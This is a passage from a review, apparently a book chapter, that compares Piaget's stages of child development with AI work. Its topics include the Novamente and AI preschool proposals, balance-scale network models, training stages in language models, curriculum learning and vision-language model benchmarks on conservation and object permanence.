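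Novamente reasoned with uncertain statements. From "most birds fly" and "Tweety is probably a bird", it could conclude that Tweety probably flies, and calculate how probable this was. The rules for such steps are not especially difficult to program, but it is hard to choose which steps to take and in what order. Goertzel and Bugaj call this choice inference control. If a system can take 20 different steps at each point, there are 8,000 possible chains of three steps and about 10 trillion chains of ten, and nearly all of them lead to no useful conclusion.

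In their view, people are not very accurate at carrying out individual steps but very good at choosing them. They thought this explained why the theorem-proving programs of the time were worse at mathematics than a mediocre university student. They therefore defined each stage by how a system controls its inferences:

| Stage | How the system chooses its steps |
|---|---|
| Infantile | It follows simple methods that its programmers built in |
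| Concrete | It uses methods that worked in similar cases before |
| Formal | It reasons about its own methods and works out better ones |
| Reflexive | It can change its own internal structures, including the ones it reasons with |

Piaget's preoperational stage becomes a transition between the first two stages. The reflexive stage has no counterpart in Piaget, because people cannot rewrite the mechanisms of their own thinking.

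A task that Goertzel and others later suggested for testing young AI systems can illustrate the difference. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. After Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Suppose the system already has all the facts and rules it needs, including the rule that people usually believe what they last saw.

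At the infantile stage, a built-in method might be to begin with the most recent fact about the object in the question. The system finds that the ball is in the blue box and answers "the blue box". The right answer was within its reach, but it requires a longer chain:

1. Sam last saw the ball in the red box.
2. Sam was outside when Ben moved it.
3. People usually believe what they last saw.
4. So Sam probably thinks the ball is in the red box.

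The built-in method does not direct the system to this chain over the others. At the concrete stage, the system has dealt with similar cases. It may have watched people search for things in the wrong place and found that it could predict this only by starting from what they had seen. It now starts from what Sam has seen and answers "the red box". It uses the same facts and rules as before, but in a different order.

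At the formal stage, the system could work out why this method succeeds and extend it to new cases, such as what Ben thinks Sam thinks. Piaget's pendulum task would require the same kind of progress. A system that reasons about its own methods could discover that it learns more by changing one factor at a time.

In this design, Goertzel and Bugaj used Piaget's idea that each stage has its own form of thinking and depends on the stage before. They gave the idea a precise meaning that a programmer could check. Goertzel has said, however, that many details of Piaget's theory need updating in light of newer developmental psychology.

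Piaget thought that children construct logic itself, but Novamente had the rules of logic from the start and only had to learn how to use them. This makes it more like Soar, which learns preferences among its operators inside a fixed framework, than like Piaget's infant. The design also depends on the part of Piaget's theory with the least support, the idea that one way of thinking governs the whole mind during a stage. A system might well control its inferences skilfully on questions about beliefs, where it has had practice, but clumsily on questions about quantities, which would put it in two stages at once, as Siegler's children were.

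The comparison with mathematics students is long out of date, because today's AI models are far better at mathematics and have learned in training which lines of reasoning are worth trying. This supports Goertzel and Bugaj's view that control is the crucial skill and that a system can learn it. But the models are neural networks that learned it without a separate set of logical rules and without anyone taking them through the four stages. No published experiment seems to show Novamente or its successors moving from one stage to the next.

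### The AI preschool

A system that is supposed to develop needs somewhere to do it. In 2009 Goertzel and Bugaj proposed a preschool for AI, which could be a real room for a robot or a virtual one for a simulated agent. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the plan. The preschool would have several learning centres:

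- a table with blocks of different shapes and sizes
- a circle of chairs where people talk with the AI
- a collection of objects for practising visual and manual skills
- a space for throwing and kicking balls
- an area where the AI watches and acts out different roles

The AI was meant to show abilities like those of a young child, without copying a child's behaviour exactly. Researchers could adapt the many tests psychologists already have for young children. The story of Sam and the red ball is one example. In another, the AI has to build a pyramid of blocks, and it should learn faster if the teacher explains the task as well as demonstrating it. In a third, a teacher moves the robot's body into a position, and the robot has to return to it after standing up normally.

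A preschool makes it harder to succeed with a narrow trick because it calls for movement, language, memory and social understanding in one place. The proposal doesn't depend on Piaget's stages being right, because a teacher can start with easy tasks and go on to harder ones whether or not the pupil's thinking changes in kind.

The preschool remained mainly a proposal. There seems to be no published record of an AI working through all of its centres, and without one it is impossible to tell whether the mix of activities would have produced general abilities or a collection of separate skills. The BabyBench competition is a loose descendant of the idea, although it concentrates on the behaviour of much younger children.

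### A roadmap with Piaget on one axis

The preschool was part of a larger plan. Researchers met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI, and 12 of them published the result in 2012. They thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common way to compare systems.

Adams and colleagues drew the roadmap as a chart. The vertical axis has Piaget's four stages, from sensorimotor to formal operational. The horizontal axis comes from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture, such as books. Full human-level intelligence is at the far corner. On this chart the researchers placed seven scenarios, each a set of tasks in a certain environment. They include:

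- learning a wide range of video games, including games the developers have never seen
- attending the preschool
- working through the reading lessons and tests of a primary school
- following lessons in a real high-school class, as a figure on a screen
- entering an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee, a test that Steve Wozniak, one of the founders of Apple, suggested

For each scenario, other researchers were to write tasks that together covered 14 areas of ability, such as perception, memory, planning and emotion. A system that did well on half of the areas in several scenarios would have made "very substantial progress". If it did well on 90% of them, its creators could say they were almost there.

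The roadmap took its list of requirements from John Laird, one of Soar's creators, and Robert Wray. Their first requirement was a fixed structure for all tasks, which Adams and colleagues replaced with the requirement that new tasks must not call for reprogramming. A system could then change its structure dramatically as it grew, as long as it made the changes itself. Soar could still qualify, because structural change was allowed but not required.

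The roadmap follows Piaget less closely than its chart suggests. The group considered putting the abilities in order but decided that this "isn't necessary". Some projects begin with perception and movement, others with language and logic, and the group did not want to favour either. It also allowed researchers to skip the early abilities. In the high-school scenario, the AI receives the classroom as ready-made symbols, and hidden human helpers can recognise speech and gestures for it. The stages therefore only label how advanced a scenario is. The group did not require AI to develop in a fixed order, although that order is the best-supported part of Piaget's account of children.

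The roadmap therefore does not support Serov's view that a general AI has to start at the sensorimotor stage, even though its chart includes Piaget.

The roadmap had a modest influence as a way to assess the state of AI. Ichise (2014), in *Discussion about Artificial General Intelligence based on Stages of Development*, took up the idea and used Piaget's theory to analyse the AI of the time. But the field did not adopt the scenarios as a shared programme, and the detailed tasks and scores that the group called for did not become a standard.

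Some of the roadmap's guesses about difficulty were wrong too. The group thought that even Pong, one of the earliest video games, might be too hard a starting point for a general game player. In 2013, a year after the roadmap appeared, researchers at DeepMind reported that a neural network had learned to play Pong from the images on the screen. They used the same method for six other games, but trained a separate network for each.

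### Assimilation and accommodation in an agent's memory

Less ambitious systems have also used Piaget's theory. López-Ortega and colleagues drew on it for a multi-agent model in 2023. *PISA* applies assimilation and accommodation to the notes a language-model agent keeps about its past conversations. It doesn't change the language model's weights, so all the growth takes place in the notes.

Before the agent starts work, PISA reads a description of its task and sets up categories for what it will need to remember, such as the user's traits or events in the user's life. Each category holds schemas, and each schema has a topic and a number of elements. Suppose that a schema on drinks already has an element for coffee. PISA then deals with a new remark in one of three ways:

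| The user mentions | What PISA does | Piaget's term |
|---|---|---|
| A new detail about how they like their coffee | Adds the detail to the coffee element | Assimilation |
| Milk, for the first time | Adds a milk element to the drinks schema | Accommodation |
| Music, for the first time | Creates a new schema | Accommodation |

To choose between them, PISA scores each existing schema from 0 to 1 for how similar it is to the remark. If the best score is below a threshold, normally 0.70, PISA creates a new schema. Otherwise it looks inside the best schema for a matching element and applies a second threshold. If two records contradict each other, PISA keeps the more reliable one active, judging reliability by how recent a record is, how good its source is and how many other records support it.

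The developers compared PISA with four other memory systems and with a language model that received the whole conversation every time. They used LOCOMO, an existing test of memory for long conversations, and AggQA, a test of their own that requires calculations with medical or financial figures scattered through a conversation. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Test | PISA | Best other memory system | Whole conversation |
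|---|---|---|---|
| LOCOMO | 74.8% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| AggQA, medical | 83.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| AggQA, financial | 69.4% | 30.6% | 70.6% |

On LOCOMO, PISA's lead over the best rival is small. Its main advantage over supplying the whole conversation is that it processed about 2,100 tokens (words and pieces of words) per question instead of about 21,000. The best rival used even fewer, about 760. PISA's gains on AggQA are much larger, but that test has only 134 questions, and the team that built PISA also wrote it.

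The developers removed two parts of the system in turn, which helps show where its gains come from. Without the detailed preparation for the task, accuracy on the medical questions fell from 83.7% to 69.4%. When the part that looks things up had no access to the memory's organisation, accuracy on the financial questions fell from 69.4% to 51.8%. Both parts help, but neither is Piaget's assimilation or accommodation. The preparation even conflicts with constructivism, because it lays out categories before the agent has had any experience.

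The developers did not remove the three-way choice, but they did vary the first threshold on one LOCOMO conversation. With a low threshold, PISA mostly added to what it had, and with a high one it created many more new schemas. Yet its overall performance stayed fairly steady for thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. If the balance between assimilation and accommodation were responsible for the gains, changing it this much should have affected performance more.

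PISA's trigger for accommodation is also weaker than Piaget's. *PISA* describes accommodation as a response to failure, in which the system finds out why a schema did not work and repairs it. But in the procedure the developers set out, whether the system accommodates depends on similarity scores, so PISA can add a schema for music when nothing has gone wrong. Piaget's infant changes a schema because the old one no longer gets her what she wants. A fairer test of his idea would run the same agent with each of two memories, one that revises its schemas only after failed tasks and one that files by similarity, and compare how well the agent does on tasks it has failed before.

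## Stage-like learning in neural networks

Researchers can use neural networks to directly test Serov's premise that a structure that stays the same cannot go through qualitative changes. They can train one network of fixed size and another that adds parts as it learns, and compare both with children on the same task.

### Four rules for a balance scale

The most common task for this purpose uses a balance scale, much like Case's beam, with evenly spaced pegs. An experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side while blocks hold the beam level, and the child predicts which side will drop when the blocks come away. Piaget worked on the task with his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder. In 1976 Siegler, whose later work showed how children mix methods of adding, reported that children's predictions fit four rules:

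1. The side with more weights drops. Distance makes no difference.
2. The side with more weights drops, but if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance drops.
3. Weight and distance both matter, but the child muddles through or guesses when they point to different sides.
4. The side with the larger product of weight and distance, its torque, drops.

Suppose three weights are on the first peg to the left and two are on the fourth peg to the right. Rules 1 and 2 predict that the left side will drop, and Rule 3 gives no definite answer. Rule 4 compares 3 × 1 with 2 × 4 and correctly predicts that the right side will drop.

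Older children tend to use later rules, but Schapiro and McClelland note in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* that only a minority of adolescents and adults use Rule 4. Children are more likely to answer correctly when the difference between the two torques is large. Someone who applies a rule should do equally well regardless of its size, so children's knowledge of balance may be a matter of degree.

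### McClelland's fixed network

In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland described a network that learned the balance-scale task with no rules built in. It has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on each side. These connect to four hidden units, which connect to two output units, one for each side. If both outputs are about equally active, the network predicts that the scale will balance. After each problem, the program changes every connection slightly to reduce the error, but it never adds units or connections.

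Two of McClelland's choices favoured the children's order. He connected two hidden units only to the weights and two only to the distances, because he assumed that people judge these separately before combining them. He also repeated the problems in which the two distances are equal until they made up 1,250 of the 1,750 training examples. He reasoned that children often lift different numbers of things but seldom compare distances from a pivot.

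The network went through the first three rules in order, but researchers dispute whether it reached the fourth. In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) objected that it kept switching between Rules 3 and 4 without settling on Rule 4. In their own trials, it could reach Rule 4 only by giving up Rules 1 and 2. They considered Rule 4 essential because some people reach it. Other modellers doubted that a network should have to reach it, since people at that level might be using an explicit formula. Soar, another fixed architecture, had reportedly learned the first three rules but not the fourth.

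### Networks that grow

Shultz and colleagues used a method called cascade-correlation. Scott Fahlman published it in 1990 with Christian Lebiere, who later helped to propose the standard model of the mind. A network of this kind builds itself as follows:

1. It starts with only input and output units, which connect directly.
2. The program adjusts the connections to the outputs until the error stops falling.
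3. It then trains a pool of candidate units so that each one's activity follows the remaining error as closely as possible.
4. It installs the best candidate, freezes that unit's incoming connections and discards the others.
5. It returns to step 2, and stops when every answer is close enough to the right one.

The researchers trained 16 networks. Each started with about 100 problems and received one more in each round of output training. About 90% of the problems had equal distances. Eleven networks went through all four rules in order. Two had reached Rule 3 and one had reached Rule 2 when training stopped. The other two went straight from Rule 2 to Rule 4, and one of these later fell back.

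The networks added 24 hidden units in total, but these explain only some of the progress. One new unit was soon followed by a move to Rule 2, seven by a move to Rule 3 and five by a move to Rule 4. Yet all 16 networks reached Rule 2, and 13 reached Rule 4. Most of these advances therefore came from adjusting existing connections, without a new unit.

Rule 2 needs no hidden units. A network without them can only multiply each input by a number and add up the results. If the multiplier for weight is much larger than the one for distance, the network follows Rule 2, because distance decides the answer only when the weights are equal.

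The sequence also depended on experience. In pilot runs without the large share of equal-distance problems, the growing networks went directly to Rules 3 and 4. A changing structure alone was therefore not enough to produce the order seen in children.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Shultz and colleagues credited a network with Rule 4 if it solved at least 20 of 24 test problems. But a network can do well on such a test without multiplying weight by distance. In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) count 200 problems, of 625 possible, in which one side has more weight and the other has its weight farther from the fulcrum. For 148 of these, adding weight and distance on each side and comparing the sums gives the right answer. The other 52 require multiplication. For example, with three weights on the second peg on one side and one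 weight on the fourth peg on the other, both sums are 5, but the torques are 6 and 4.

*Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen, 2007) found strong evidence that cascade-correlation networks do not master torque. The networks also acquired some rules that nobody had seen in people. Dandurand and Shultz got a similar result on torque with 20 growing networks that learned only from examples. These networks did well on problems that addition can solve and badly on the rest. Shultz's group had found that growing networks can learn to multiply if they practise on enough torque problems, but those networks did not go through the earlier rules.

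To get all four rules in order, Dandurand and Shultz combined three networks. The first learned from examples and reached Rule 3. The second then trained on 25 torque problems and could recruit a ready-made unit that calculates the difference between the two torques. The third estimated how reliable the first network's answer was. If this estimate was below 0.95, the system used the second network's answer. The combined system solved more than 90% of new torque problems.

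| | McClelland's fixed network | Growing networks | Growing networks with a torque lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes, all 16 | Yes |
| Rule 3 | Yes | Yes, 14 of 16 | Yes |
| Rule 4, judged by overall score | Unstable | Yes, 13 of 16 | Yes |
| Problems that only multiplication solves | No result given | Poor | Over 90% correct |

The lesson is a reasonable model of how people learn the formula, since most who know it seem to have learned it at school. But it means a teacher supplied the final step, as with the number words in Carey's account of counting. Growth enabled the network to learn the formula but did not produce the formula.

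### Is the change in children sudden?

In 2001 Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas looked for signs that children switch abruptly from Rule 1 to Rule 2. They gave 314 children aged six to ten a series of problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. A child who suddenly grasps that distance matters should start answering correctly at some point and continue to the end. Another sign is hysteresis, in which a child starts using distance when the difference is large and stops only when it has shrunk below the size at which she started.

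McClelland's original network showed neither pattern because nothing in it changed during the test. Without adding any units, Schapiro and McClelland introduced random noise and let the network's attention to weight and to distance change after each answer, in whichever direction made that answer more definite.

| Pattern of answers | Children | Extended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored distance throughout | 31.8% | 29.5% |
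| Used distance throughout | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Started using distance and continued to the end | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Used distance only above a certain difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |

A fixed network can therefore produce the signs of a sudden switch, but it doesn't reproduce all of the children's behaviour. Between a test at the start and another later in the session, 6.7% of children jumped from the score typical of Rule 1 to the one typical of Rule 2, compared with 0.4% of the network's sessions. But 57% of the children who improved from the Rule 1 score scored between the two. The change seems gradual for many children and faster than the model can explain for some.

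### Sudden learning from smooth training

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly when a simple fixed network makes such jumps. The network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to predict the item's properties, such as whether it can move or has petals. The network is linear, meaning that its units only add up their inputs. It has one hidden layer and therefore two layers of connections, which makes it the simplest kind of deep network.

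The training data contain patterns, each of which links a group of items to properties that go together. A pattern's strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. The difference between animals and plants is a strong pattern, and the difference between birds and fish is a weaker one. If the connections start close to zero, the network learns each pattern according to this formula:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

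Here a is how much of the pattern the network has learned at time t, and a₀ is the small amount present at the start. The constant τ sets the timescale and is larger when each adjustment is smaller. Over time, a rises from a₀ to s. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, both with a₀ = 0.001, the strong one is half learned at (τ/6) · ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, and the weak one at (τ/2) · ln 999, or about 3.45τ. The table compares these results with those for a shallow network, which has a single layer of connections and starts from almost nothing.

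| Time | Strong pattern, deep network | Weak pattern, deep network | Either pattern, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The deep network learns slowly at first because a change in either layer has little effect on the answer while the other layer's weights are near zero. As the weights in one layer grow, the other layer learns faster, until the network has learned the pattern. A shallow network has no such delay and learns both patterns at the same rate.

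A smaller a₀ makes the wait longer but hardly changes how long the rise takes. The strong pattern takes about 0.73τ to go from 10% to 90%, however long the wait. After a long enough wait, the rise looks like a jump, although the learning rule never changes and each adjustment is small.

The formula also explains some mistakes. After the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but before it separates birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly becomes stronger for a while. The training data include a flying canary but no flying salmon, and the network still treats the two animals alike. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. They proved that a shallow network never makes such errors.

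The result is exact only for linear networks with small initial connections and inputs that are largely uncorrelated. But *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which presented an earlier version of the theory, notes that simulations of nonlinear networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

### Stages in the training of language models

A language model's architecture normally stays the same throughout training. Researchers look for stages by comparing checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved during training. Like roboticists, they use "stage" loosely, often for any period that differs measurably from the one before.

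One way to look for stages in learning is to check whether a network's behaviour and its internal activity change at the same time. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports tests of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, scored close to chance (50%) after training on 128 million tokens and above 90% after four billion. Activity in its middle layers changed markedly over the same period, so the jump was probably not just a product of the test. Accuracy then stayed stable up to 286 billion tokens.

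Another approach is to identify which parts of the network form and when. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a language model:

1. It learns common pairs of tokens.
2. It learns longer patterns, some of them with gaps.
3. "Previous-token heads" begin to form. These pass on to each position which token came just before it.
4. "Induction heads" begin to form. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.
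5. Something else changes, but the researchers could not determine what.

The third and fourth stages fit Piaget's idea that one stage is a precondition for the next. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, an induction head can predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. It relies on a previous-token head, which records that the earlier "Potter" came after "Harry".

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how the model OLMo-2-7B represented questions about people in a text at ten checkpoints during training. At the first checkpoint, after five billion tokens, the model represented a question mainly by which person the question named. Still early in training, it began to represent the question by the order in which the text mentioned the people. This happened before the model could use the order to find the answer, so a test of its answers alone could have missed the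 change.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared the order in which abilities appear. They gave 91 small tasks to models from four families, at about 20 checkpoints each over the first trillion tokens. An ability counted as present once accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. It typically appeared in this order:

1. copying a word, and working out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases
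2. changing a word to capitals or lower case
3. changing its grammatical form, such as "run" to "running"
4. tasks that need knowledge, such as translation
5. arithmetic in several steps and other difficult or combined tasks

The order was similar across models. The average rank correlation was 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two models, one trained mainly on code and the other on ordinary language, still had a correlation of 0.87.

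Prerequisites were less strict than Piaget's theory would require. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined ability appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three before both. Checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and abilities that appeared in the same interval counted as in the right order. At that spacing, the whole jump in Pythia-1B's grammar would fall between two checkpoints.

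The results also depend on how learning is measured. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold as a share of each model's own best score, the agreement between models dropped substantially. A strict test can also make smooth progress look sudden. If errors are independent and a model's accuracy on each token of a five-token answer rises steadily from 60% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 8% to 59%. A jump in a score is therefore better evidence of a stage when something inside the model changes at the same time.

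### Does it help to start with easy material?

If later abilities depend on earlier ones, it might help to train a network on easy examples first. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language. Some sentences contained clauses inside other clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when he mixed simple and complex sentences from the start but succeeded when he began with simple ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he limited its memory to a few words at first and gradually extended it, a form of constraint lifting. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language.

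In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage of starting with simple sentences. Their networks learned similar languages from the full mixture, and starting simple often made the results worse. They suspected that Elman's network had failed partly because its initial connections were too small. The formula of Saxe and colleagues suggests why this could matter, at least in simpler networks. Smaller initial connections delay visible learning, so a network that only needs more time can look as if it has failed.

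Recent results for language models are mixed. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) reports that adding simple texts to the training data brought no overall improvement, but training on them first did. Starting with everyday language and ending with simple texts harmed learning. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ordered the same ten billion tokens by six measures of difficulty. Five of the easy-first orders beat a random order up to about four billion tokens, but by the end of training the advantage was small or gone.

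Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They ordered the data by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. Models with up to 160 million weights trained more stably with these orders than with a random one, but the difference was mostly gone at 410 million.

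Ordering the training data by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, though not in the largest of these models. Ordering it by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. Each order also changed when different sources, such as computer code, appeared in training, so difficulty may not explain the differences.

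Elgaar and Amiri also checked whether the order of the data changes the phases of training. They described each checkpoint by 14 measurements of the model's weights and used a statistical method to assign it to a phase. The smallest models went through the same phases whatever the order of the data, although the time spent in each varied. They fixed the number of phases at five, so they could have missed a smaller one. Easy-first training seems to help small models and short training runs, but none of these experiments shows that a network needs it to acquire later abilities.

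### What has to change

These results contradict Serov's premise if "structure" means a system's modules or its learning rule, two of the things critics call "static". McClelland's network, the deep linear network and the language models kept both unchanged, but still passed through distinct periods as the strength of their connections changed. If Serov also counts those strengths as structure, then an ordinary neural network has a changing structure, and his argument no longer rules it out.

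A network has to grow if it starts too small for the problem. However long it trains, a network with no hidden units cannot learn to predict the lamp that lights when exactly one of two switches is on, which Drescher's program would probably also have missed. Cascade-correlation can solve the problem by adding units. But a designer can also include enough units from the start without deciding what any of them will do, which requires much less of the designer than laying out the parts of a mind.

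A jump in performance is not enough to count as a stage in Piaget's sense, which requires a new way of thinking that appears across many tasks. The salmon error and the switch from names to order of mention come closer, because they show a change in how a network represents things. But both are narrow, and the abilities that Liu and colleagues tracked appeared one after another instead of in large groups.

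Neural networks have uneven abilities, but so do children, so unevenness does little to distinguish them. Networks whose architecture never changes also learn in a regular order and reorganise some of their concepts, as children do.

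## Current AI models and the order of abilities

A language model learns mostly from text that adults wrote, and it never handles objects as an infant does. If abstract thought has to rest on sensing and acting, as Serov holds, such a model should be bad at it. Many current models also accept pictures and video, so researchers can give them versions of the tests that psychologists give to children and see which abilities they have.

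### Twelve abilities in Piaget's order

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models on 12 abilities arranged by Piaget's stages. Their test, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, with more than 95 for each ability. None of the abilities belongs to the preoperational stage, which the researchers regard as a transition. They tested each model with 11 prompts and rotated the answer options so that a preference for option A would not help. Twenty people recruited online provided a human baseline.

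The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two OpenAI models from 2024.

| Stage | Ability | What the questions test | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary | Where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity | That a partly hidden object is still one object | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | That a hidden object still exists | 88 | 53 | 57 |
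| Sensorimotor | Spatiality | Where things are in relation to each other | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy | That an object can look different without changing | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | How objects move and affect each other | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking | What somebody else can see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation | That a quantity survives a change in appearance | 89 | 70 | 78 |
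| Concrete operational | Hierarchical relation | How classes fit inside larger classes | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Formal operational | Intentionality | What somebody wants | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | How a mechanism works | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | How to use an object to reach a goal | 92 | 97 | 98 |

The best model in the comparison, o1, averaged 75%, against 87% for people. It averaged 70% on the sensorimotor abilities, 71% on the concrete operational ones and 90% on the formal ones. People did about equally well on all three groups. Across all the models, the gap between early and late abilities was statistically significant after a correction for guessing.

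GPT-4o did worst on the middle group, averaging 57%, so the order is not a simple reversal of Piaget's. The gap between the first and last groups also depends on which abilities count as late. Piaget saw children use a stick to fetch things before age two, so tool use could reasonably go with the sensorimotor abilities. Moving it there shrinks the gap from 21 points to 12 for o1, and from 16 to 6 for GPT-4o.

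Some of the questions also require more than the ability they are named after. In one type of question on object permanence, a video shows a ball under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to find the ball. A model could fail by losing track of the cup, even if it represents the ball as still existing. Psychologists had the same problem interpreting babies' failure to search under a cloth. Accuracy rose by more than six percentage points when the prompt explained the concept behind the question, which suggests that the models contained knowledge they had not used.

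### Size, dependence and shortcuts

Larger models usually perform better, but Li and colleagues found that seven of the nine early abilities (sensorimotor and concrete operational) improved significantly less with size than the formal operational ones did. Perspective-taking got worse in larger models, which the researchers suspect reflects an egocentric bias, like that of a young child who assumes that everyone sees what she sees. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not clearly better than similar models without that training, and they were worse at perspective-taking.

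If late abilities depended on early ones, models that were good at the early ones should also be good at the late ones. But scores on object permanence, spatiality and continuity were only weakly related to scores on most of the later abilities. Scores on most of the 12 abilities did predict how well a model would do on 26 other public tests, though. These correlations can't show whether late abilities depend on early ones, because better models tend to do better at everything and noisy questions can hide a real connection. A test would have to improve an early ability and measure whether the later one changed, as in the experiment that used transparent buckets to teach infants to look for an opening.

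Li and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from understanding. For 45 questions, they made a twin with the same wording but a picture changed to reverse the correct answer. One original question shows a bridge that only seems to narrow in the distance, so its twin must show a bridge that really does narrow. A model that has merely learned that bridges keep their width will get the original right and the twin wrong.

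Most models beat chance on both the originals and the twins, but they did worse than people, and almost none did equally well on both. A sizeable group, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the twins. Larger models were no closer to the human pattern. Forty-five pairs is a small sample, but the method is good because it detects when a model has learned the usual answer and gives it regardless of what the task shows.

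### Conservation on video

The right answer to a standard conservation question is always "the same", so a model that always gives that answer gets a perfect score. To prevent this, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 192 standard videos with one in which the quantity changes. The standard videos cover the number of coins in a row, the length of a straw, the size of a piece of playdough and the volume of a liquid. The paper reported results in March 2026 for 112 models, which saw between 3 and 16 frames of each video and chose from three answers.

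The models' overall accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, and most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Six people averaged 98%. Models that did better on the standard videos tended to do worse on the twins of those videos.

The researchers then counted how often a model got both videos of a pair right. 82 of the 112 models did so for less than 10% of pairs. Random guessing would get one pair in nine right, or 11%, so these models' errors were systematic. Most tended to answer "the same". Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, got more than a third of the pairs right.

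The models' habit of answering "the same" seems to come from text. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, 62 models still answered this way in 71% to 86% of cases, depending on the original answer. With real videos of conservation, accuracy was only about 60%.

Four-year-olds misjudge the amount of liquid in a glass because they go by appearances. The typical model makes almost the opposite mistake. It correctly answers that the amount is unchanged when nothing has been added, but gives the same answer when somebody has added liquid. It has learned the conclusion that children reach in the concrete operational stage, but it can't tell when that conclusion applies.

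Showing models more frames didn't reliably help. Asking them to reason step by step made them worse on number and length, and giving 12 models a definition of conservation didn't remove the imbalance. Model size explained only 2% of the variation in scores on the standard videos and 24% on the twins.

Luo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that most of these models analyse each frame as a still picture and are poor at combining frames over time. They examined the internal workings of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same", it had given more weight to the first frame and was more confident than when it answered correctly. That looks like a failure to notice the change rather than the lack of any idea of quantity. The "cannot" in the study's title is too strong, since the best models it covers are from 2025.

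### A "cognitive age"

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, tried something different in May 2026. They told agents to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16 and gave them ten tests in a web browser. The tests follow the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which compares a child with others of the same age and does not use Piaget's stages. An average child scores 100, and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. Converted to that scale, GPT-5.4's results were:

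| Age it was told to be | Verbal | Working memory | Visual and abstract puzzles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| 13 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

Most of the scores fall as the agent's assigned age rises because the comparison gets harder. Before adjustment for age, the agent's total hardly changed, from 53% of the possible points as a seven-year-old to 52% as a sixteen-year-old.

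No single "cognitive age" fits these results. GPT-5.4 scored far above sixteen-year-olds on tasks involving words and remembered sequences, and well below seven-year-olds on visual puzzles. Every prompt mentioned an age, so the model may have performed below its best. The speed scores may partly reflect how slowly an agent operates a browser.

Shen and colleagues could make the strongest models behave more like children of different ages by imposing detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning. GPT-5.4's total score then rose steadily, from 41% for the youngest age band to 50% for the oldest. This rise was not development, because the same model was used for every age band and the researchers had worked out the limits for each from recordings and writing by real children.

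### Rapid gains on visual puzzles

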